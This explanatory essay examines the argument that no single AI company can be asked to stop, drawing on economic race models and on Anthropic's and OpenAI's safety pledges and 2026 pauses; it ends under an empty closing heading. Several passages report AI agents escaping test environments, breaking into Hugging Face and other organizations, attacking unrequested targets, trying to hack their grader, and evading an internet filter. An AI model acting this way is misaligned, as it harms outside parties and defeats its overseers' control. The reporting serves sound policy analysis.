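# Joint commitments by large AI companies and the limits of single-company pledges

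## What is the argument that no single AI company can be asked to stop?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Since 2023 they have promised, individually and jointly, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and in certain cases delay or stop work they cannot make safe. Their leaders warn that the technology could escape human control, yet the companies keep building it. When critics ask why, the usual answer is that one company's restraint would achieve little because its rivals would carry on.

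In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, backed the general direction of his proposal. The White House science adviser told the companies that they were free to stop if they believed their products were dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) acknowledged that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time. They attributed the developers' reluctance to competition, a government that does not want to lose its edge over China, and the share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were then planning.

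### The argument step by step

1. Several companies, in more than one country, can build powerful AI.
2. If one of them stops, the others continue.
3. The company that stops therefore loses its position, and the world is no safer.
4. It is therefore unreasonable to ask any one company to stop.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and calls a stop or pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), written from outside the industry, states: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." It adds that a company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the front.

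Many people inside the companies agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company, and every country, is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. But a company that is unwilling to stop alone may still be able to. If each company continues only because it expects the others to, then step 2 is true partly because people believe the argument.

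The companies' earlier objections to a pause were different. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, Altman objected that it missed most of the technical nuance and did not explain where a pause was needed, as Inc. Russia recalled in July 2026. Amodei's objection, which he repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that nobody could have used the extra time well, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak models of 2023. He now thinks that current models are very useful for safety research and that even a year or two would help greatly. By September 2026, Altman was also telling staff that OpenAI might adjust its pace, possibly together with other developers, though some might not agree, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a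 desacelerar* (2026). With the older objections gone or weakened, the argument against stopping depends much more on how rivals behave.

### Who can build powerful AI

Step 1 is a claim about how many firms can build frontier models, which is limited mainly by computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democratic countries have a substantial lead in it. Compute on this scale is too expensive for most firms. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

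A frontier company is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. *AI #195* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists their November releases: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and the small Hydrogen and larger Neon from Google. Astra equalled Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and trailed it by three points on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. A week later, *AI #196* noted that early reactions to Neon were very favourable. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also train large models, but whether they count as frontier companies depends on how close to the top a developer has to be.

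Other strong developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without asking its maker. The most prominent case in 2026 is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reported that after its release Dean Ball, who leads strategic forecasting at OpenAI, said such models could undermine the business of the leading developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all Chinese, have also published the weights of strong models. But Alibaba has usually kept the weights of its largest "Max" versions private, so the appearance of Qwen4 Max in November does not by itself mean that the weights of another top model are public.

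Open weights lengthen the list in step 1, since a group that could never afford to train such a model can still adapt one. Released copies also can't be recalled. Much depends on how far these models lag behind the leading ones, which can be measured.

### What a company can promise

The argument is about stopping, but most of the 2026 proposals are about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without ending development. Amodei insists on this distinction, and Altman made the same one in September. A company gives up less by pacing than by stopping, and how much less depends on who else has agreed.

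A single-company pledge is a promise one company makes about its own conduct, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic made one in September when it committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. A joint commitment is the same promise made together by several companies, without the force of law, such as the voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September. A conditional pledge is a promise to act if other named companies do the same.

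A common rule applies to every competing developer at once, by agreement or by law. *AI leaders beg* (2026), a story from the news site Axios republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Amodei's proposals to the US Congress in November include such a rule. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei argues in the story that only a legal mandate can make everyone comply.

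Step 2 applies most strongly to single-company pledges. A company that makes a conditional pledge gives up little until the others act, and a common rule prevents rivals from continuing if it covers all of them. But a company acting alone can still do a good deal to which the argument does not apply. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each developer to publish who has the authority to stop a project and how long checking takes compared with building. They chose this measure because it reveals no technical secrets and does not require anyone to slow down.

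### Ineffective, unfair, or not a duty

Steps 3 and 4 conflate three claims: that one company halting alone would not work, that it would be unfair to that company, and that the company has no duty to halt. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others.

The claim that a halt is ineffective is a prediction. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the second. If the leader halts and nobody else changes speed, the second company reaches the next level of capability three months after the leader would have. If the second company halts instead, the date does not change. On these assumptions, a lone halt delays the next level by at most the gap between first and second place. The November scores suggest that this gap is narrow, but public scores are only a rough guide because companies also hold unreleased models. Economic models of racing drop the assumption that rivals keep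 to their old speed, and their results can either support the claim or contradict it.

"No safer" is also too broad, because a halt prevents the accidents that the halting company's own systems would have caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If OpenAI had stopped the work involved beforehand, that break-in would not have happened, whatever Anthropic or Google did. The argument is much stronger for dangers that arise once anyone reaches a certain capability.

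A stronger version of the argument is that a lone halt makes matters worse. One contributor to an older Effective Altruism Forum debate, under *AI pause will likely backfire*, wrote that a single company's halt lacks credibility without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. This assumes that the company that stops is more careful than those that continue. Amodei believes something similar about Anthropic. He describes a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company spreads because job candidates tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. But if one company's conduct influences its rivals this strongly, step 2 cannot be taken for granted. Amodei could answer that companies copy practices that require little sacrifice but would not copy a halt. That is plausible, but the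 hiring example does not settle it.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) disputes the prediction on different grounds. He proposes that a company stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if the others do not follow. This would limit how far the company falls behind and test whether rivals respond. Irving doubts that a conditional pledge would be easier to obtain, because it would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do.

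A separate objection is that a lone halt would be unfair even if it worked perfectly, because one company would bear the burden while everyone shared the benefit. The burden on Anthropic would be real, since it sold shares to the public in November and its compute agreements include commitments that stretch years ahead. But it chose to enter those agreements while warning about the risks, which weakens its claim to sympathy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in September that companies that want to slow down should do so without asking permission, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, an Israeli news report. He also rejects the obvious remedy of equal rules for all companies, arguing that they would burden small developers more because large ones can more easily absorb fixed costs. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms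 it is supposed to restrain.

Around the start of November, a public quarrel began over whether an AI company has a duty to halt. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He defines it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

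Mowshowitz answers that "someone else will do it" has never excused taking part in a grave wrong. He concedes that one might still take part after weighing costs and benefits, but not that doing so would be innocent. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) applies the test of acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A plan to race ahead because one's own side is good fails this test, since every side can adopt it. On both accounts, a company's duty to stop does not depend on whether stopping alone would be effective.

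Amodei leaves room for such a duty. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, and he does not make this depend on what rivals do. So for him, steps 1 to 3 justify continuing only when combined with the belief that careful development can keep the risk acceptably low. Altman has said something similar about pacing. He wrote in September that no competitive pressure among American companies can justify recklessness and that they need not wait for a law before acting, ynet reported. A reader who thinks the danger is much greater than Amodei does could accept everything he says about competition and still conclude that Anthropic should stop.

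### What the argument depends on

Evidence could settle whether a halt by one company would be ineffective, though it will not settle the moral dispute. The answer depends largely on how rivals respond. They might speed up to take the company's place, keep their pace, or slow down because the competitor they feared has gone. The four steps rely on the assumption that rivals would continue.

How fast capabilities spread also matters. If followers learn mainly from what the leaders release, a leader that holds back also slows the companies behind it. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, suggests measuring how much of each release by a non-American developer derives from the public capabilities of American models. A high share would mean that American restraint alone could do nearly as much as a global agreement, and sooner, while a low share would support step 3.

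It is also hard to bind every developer that matters. A common rule for American companies removes the excuse that American rivals will continue, but the same four steps then apply to countries. Amodei has accepted the argument at that level. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down was "absolutely correct". ynet reported that the Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, has dismissed his plan as a Cold War manoeuvre to hold back Chinese technology. Compute is so expensive that the number of companies able to train frontier models is small enough to regulate. Open weights make regulation harder, because a rule on training doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

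## Why would one company's restraint change so little?

How rivals respond to a company that slows down depends on what they gain from speed and how much of the danger they count as their own. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The companies in his model compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all. In his main scenario, one of three companies almost stops its capability research. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would result if all three followed the same limit.

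### What each company weighs

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes its models stronger). Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each company chooses only what share to put into capability research, and it keeps that share for the whole period.

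Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a slower company has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI or a failure on that scale. Part of the danger builds up each month that a powerful AI system is in use. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both, and in Gan's numbers, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

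Delay therefore exposes the companies to danger for more months, but they reach each stage knowing more about safety. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither a single company nor the whole industry would want to slow down. This was essentially Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023.

Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay "the value of a month" and writes it V. It is the amount by which that month lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 0.01 is a probability of about 1%, while a probability of 75% requires a hazard of about 1.39. In the main scenario, V is high when companies research fast and falls as they slow down. A company slows until V has fallen to the lowest value for which it would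 accept another month of delay. Gan calls this value its hurdle. For companies racing one another, the condition is:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, and sets it to maximise their joint payoff, the condition is:

V = r

The symbols stand for the following:

- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a company values a payoff that comes one month later.
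- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival improves a company's chance of commercial leadership, which the model treats as a prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end. The remainder is the ordinary business that every company keeps if no catastrophe happens.

To see where the racing condition comes from, suppose one company speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. It runs only one of N development efforts, so it adds V/N to the industry's cumulative hazard. It ignores the fact that the other companies would also lose everything in a catastrophe. It gains r because its payoff comes sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N because it is more likely to win the prize. It keeps speeding up until V/N equals the sum of these two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition above. Under a common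 rule, all the companies arrive a month earlier together, so the full hazard V counts, no company's chance of winning the prize changes, and the only gain is r.

Gan's main scenario has three companies (N = 3), with r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. A racing company would therefore refuse any month of delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by less than about 0.083, while the three companies acting together would accept one that lowered it by 0.0025.

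The prize accounts for most of the difference, even though κ = 0.075 describes a fairly mild contest. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

### Scenario numbers, not forecasts

When the three companies race, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, the research share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

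These figures are assumptions or results calculated from them, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50% research share and then chose κ so that racing companies would settle on it. The 69 months and the 6% are outputs that depend on all of these assumptions. The model therefore cannot show that companies are racing this hard, only that if they are, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses explain little of it, since together they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points.

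A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt lasting almost six years, which few people in the industry have proposed. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. That rule sets the research share at 7.7% and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 47%. It is closer to what the companies mean by pacing, but it leaves a much higher risk than the headline result.

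### When one company slows

Gan then holds one company at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best response. Without restraint, all three would put 50% into research and the probability of catastrophe would be 75%.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if one company slows | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt the share | Part of the joint reduction that one company achieves |
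|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The fall from 75% to 57% is small beside the fall to 6%, but it is nearly two-thirds of what a joint delay of up to a year would achieve. Most of it does not depend on the rivals' response. If they had stayed at 50%, Gan's hazard formula would give about 61%, because the restrained company's own systems would have become much less dangerous. This result depends on his assumption that each company causes a third of the danger. If the danger came mainly from the first company to reach a certain capability, a lone halt would achieve less.

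The results are more relevant to fairness. Gan does not report how each company fares, but the figures can be calculated from his payoff formula. The company that almost halts would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. Each rival's would roughly double, because the two would split the chance of winning that the restrained company lost and would also face less danger. Under a common rule, each company's expected payoff would be more than three times what it is in the race.

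When one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But a company's speed affects its chance of winning most when that chance is about even, so a rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half also has more reason to hurry. Gan shows that, for small changes, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one company's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less.

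With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three companies it is 3, the same as the ratio in his main scenario, so a small act of restraint has almost no effect on the others. With four companies it rises to 8. The claim that rivals will rush to fill the gap is therefore more plausible when an industry has many companies, or when leading the market is worth little more than coming second.

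Gan concludes that a voluntary promise by all three companies to adopt the common share would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about safety audits. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so it leaves the hurdle in the model unchanged. Audits might still push companies to spend more on safety. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule on speed applied as well. That 54% is still slightly better than the result when one company almost halts. If audits made safety research more productive instead, the companies would race faster and cancel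 between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Gan does not model how well auditors do their work.

### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, companies slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule.

If the companies publish all their findings, they work from the same body of knowledge and arrive together. A company that does more research makes everyone arrive sooner, so its chance of the prize stays at one in N and there is no reward for trying to get ahead. Its research also changes the shared danger and arrival date in the same proportion. It therefore faces the same choice as the whole industry and stops where V = r. Full publication brings the research share down to 0.06%, whereas removing the prize but keeping findings private would leave it at 0.33%, with a 12% probability of catastrophe.

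Gan names three reasons why real releases fall short of this. A company that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which restores part of the contest. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them an advantage worth racing for. And foreign rivals can read what the companies publish, which Gan's model leaves out. The model also omits deliberate harm done with published findings, because its catastrophe is a loss of control. Publishing findings also differs from releasing an AI model's weights, since a company can release weights and keep its training methods private.

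### When rivals can cooperate

In older models of AI races, a lone company's caution achieves less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose a level of safety once, before a race that only one can win. A team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster, so a careful team that loses has done nothing to prevent one.

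If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Their enmity, e, ranges from 0 if they do not mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When e and μ are both 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If every team knows how capable all the others are, these figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

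More competitors usually mean more danger in later work too. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% when two companies race and 81% when four do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the industry is split among more firms. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

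*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and claims that fear of catastrophe does not slow a race at all. A catastrophe would hit the leader and the follower alike, so the risk cancels out when a company compares leading with following. The risk cancels out only if the company's own speed does not affect how likely a catastrophe is. In Gan's model, speed does affect that likelihood, and each company takes part of this effect into account.

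What would have to change for rivals to hold back together? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five conditions that help:

- each company trusts the others to cooperate
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates alone
- a company gains little by cheating on those who cooperate
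- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates

Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, which companies can do while still competing. Suppose the other side cooperates with probability p. A company's payoff is a if both sides cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cheats on a cooperating rival, and d if neither cooperates. In this model, the company cooperates when its expected payoff from doing so is higher than from not doing so, or pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

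Gan's formula gives values for this rule if cooperation means keeping to the common research share and both rivals act alike. If the payoff from an all-out race is 1, a company gets about 3.3 when all three cooperate and 0.8 when it cooperates alone. It gets about 5.7 if it puts 5% of its compute into research while the others stay at 0.06%. A company does better by cheating whatever the others do, so no amount of trust would make it cooperate in a single round. Something has to change the payoffs, most obviously by reducing the gain from cheating.

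Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the others' past behavior. They also doubt that being first is always a big advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responded.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a model in which companies can respond to each other. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of full speed, and danger arises when the more capable firm moves ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

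- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and lasting joint restraint is impossible.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can be stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

In the middle range, the same two firms facing the same danger may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which falls within a middle range of 0.5 to 1. If the firms start level, joint pacing yields 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing yields about 0.345. But a leader that slows temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a leader that is sure its rival will never slow will race to avoid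 it. If the leader thinks its rival might respond, slowing can be the better choice, which supports Irving's proposal of a trial halt.

Above the upper limit, the companies' argument fails even on their own terms. A leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because the safer interval is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

Fudenberg and Koh also show how a threat can sustain a promise. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after any breach. If the danger is low enough for that threat to be credible, the arrangement works as long as both firms would rather pace together than race each other at every later stage. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary promise would collapse therefore depends heavily on his assumption that companies choose their research share once and never react.

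The threat works only if a breach becomes visible. Companies develop models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay during which a firm can race without its rival noticing. By the time the rival responds, the firm that raced has a lasting lead. At middle levels of danger, pacing continues only if the delay is short enough, but when the danger is high enough, pacing continues however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on internal progress before release.

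This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but that finding applies to a race run once, where a company that learns of a close rival can only cut its precautions. In a continuing relationship, the company can also check that its rival is keeping a promise, and hold back for as long as the rival does. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so their situation is more like a continuing relationship, at least until one of them gains a lead that the others cannot close.

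### How far to trust the model

In Gan's model, companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so the roughly 95% of compute that his common rule devotes to serving customers adds nothing to their payoffs. Counting revenue from those customers would reduce what companies lose through restraint. But better models also draw customers from rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where profits depend on capability throughout. Leaving out this revenue could therefore bias Gan's result in either direction.

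Leaving out foreign rivals makes the common rule look more effective. If the rule bound only two of the three companies and the third, in another country, stayed at 50% research, Gan's hazard formula would give a catastrophe probability of about 40% instead of 6%. His payoff formula suggests that the third company would also gain by slowing, since it would be more than four years ahead and have a lot to lose. A government that cares about military advantage might not reason this way.

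Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, for example because a system still under control can help make its successors safe. This assumption favors speed, because a company that hurries gets through the dangerous period sooner. But the danger may continue, and a company that had hurried would then face it with less safety knowledge. In that case, delay would probably be worth more than the model implies, for a single company as well as for the industry.

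The explanation of why companies race depends most on the assumed level of danger. If Gan starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe, removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If he first makes each company count the whole hazard its research adds, removing the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap, because the prize and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other. The average of the two figures is 65%. If he starts from a 25% probability instead, the average falls to 44%, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 4%.

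If the danger of a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, no value of κ makes racing companies choose a research share of 50%, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would push them above 50% even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but they do not cover a full-speed takeoff, which he expects to be more dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger of a full-speed takeoff is that low could still conclude that companies move too fast, but could not use this model to blame the contest for commercial leadership.

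## What has happened when one company held back?

Economic models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Real cases are few and recent. They are written pledges, several of which the companies have since loosened, and a series of pauses and delays between August and November 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. It grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If its models outgrew its ability to comply, Anthropic had to pause training until it caught up, according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. This pledge applied regardless of what other companies did.

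Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge on an expectation about its rivals that no pause had tested.

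In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory studies take so long that stronger models exist before the results arrive.
- The US government had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
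- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organization RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The problems with testing and security would remain even if Anthropic had no competitors. They are reasons to doubt that a company can make its strongest models safe enough, and the old policy required a pause if Anthropic could not. Competition explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise a pause. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

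The new policy still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

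Anthropic promises no delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when its old pledge would have mattered most. The promise that depends on a clear lead may seldom apply, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy kept the appendix that contains these promises.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more. Both can be true. Anthropic had openly reserved the right to revise the policy, but an unconditional promise offers little assurance if the company can make it conditional before it has to act on it.

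A company that can amend its own pledge may do so for convenience as well as under pressure from rivals. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published everything it had promised about the fourth level when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need third-level safeguards, in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. According to Anthropic's change log, the company removed the promise in March 2025 because keeping it would have added unnecessary complexity. The log's explanation does not mention competitors.

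### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI loosened its promises differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. But if another leading developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it may make the change only if it:

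- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The clause is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because OpenAI protects few people by refusing help that criminals can already get from an unprotected rival model. This reasoning does not apply to a model that escapes control, because a rival's dangerous system does not make OpenAI's less dangerous. The condition about overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

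The requirement to remain more protective than the careless rival sets a low standard. If one developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, any number of others could adopt the same clause and reduce their safeguards until they were just slightly better than that developer's. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Another company's careless release could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had used the clause.

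OpenAI's clause is weak as a threat of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because a company that has already skipped safeguards loses little if OpenAI relaxes its own. The clause may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

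On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Axios linked OpenAI's new safety measures to the break-in and to its finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level even during development, so this written pledge may have contributed to the pause.

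OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

OpenAI began a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. On 28 September, it halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

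OpenAI halted important work twice and cancelled an October release, yet GPT-6.2 Astra's scores in November kept the company at or near the front. The companies argue that a company that stops will lose its position. OpenAI kept its position, but its stops lasted only weeks, and a year-long stop would be a much harder test.

Some rivals also held back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

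These decisions may have had a common cause. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September, Google disclosed three break-ins from May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Several companies had found the same kind of failure in their own systems, so each had a reason to be more careful regardless of what OpenAI did.

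Meanwhile, new models kept appearing:

- Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, the Hindustan Times reported.
- SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac.
- DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg.
- Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 9to5Google reported.

These releases show that rivals did not stop when OpenAI did. Companies train and test models well before releasing them, so the releases are not evidence that rivals sped up. To detect a response, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each company put into research before and after the pause.

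OpenAI's pauses addressed failures in its own systems, so they could reduce danger even if every rival continued. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would pause to reduce a danger that rivals could create just as easily.

### Anthropic's delay

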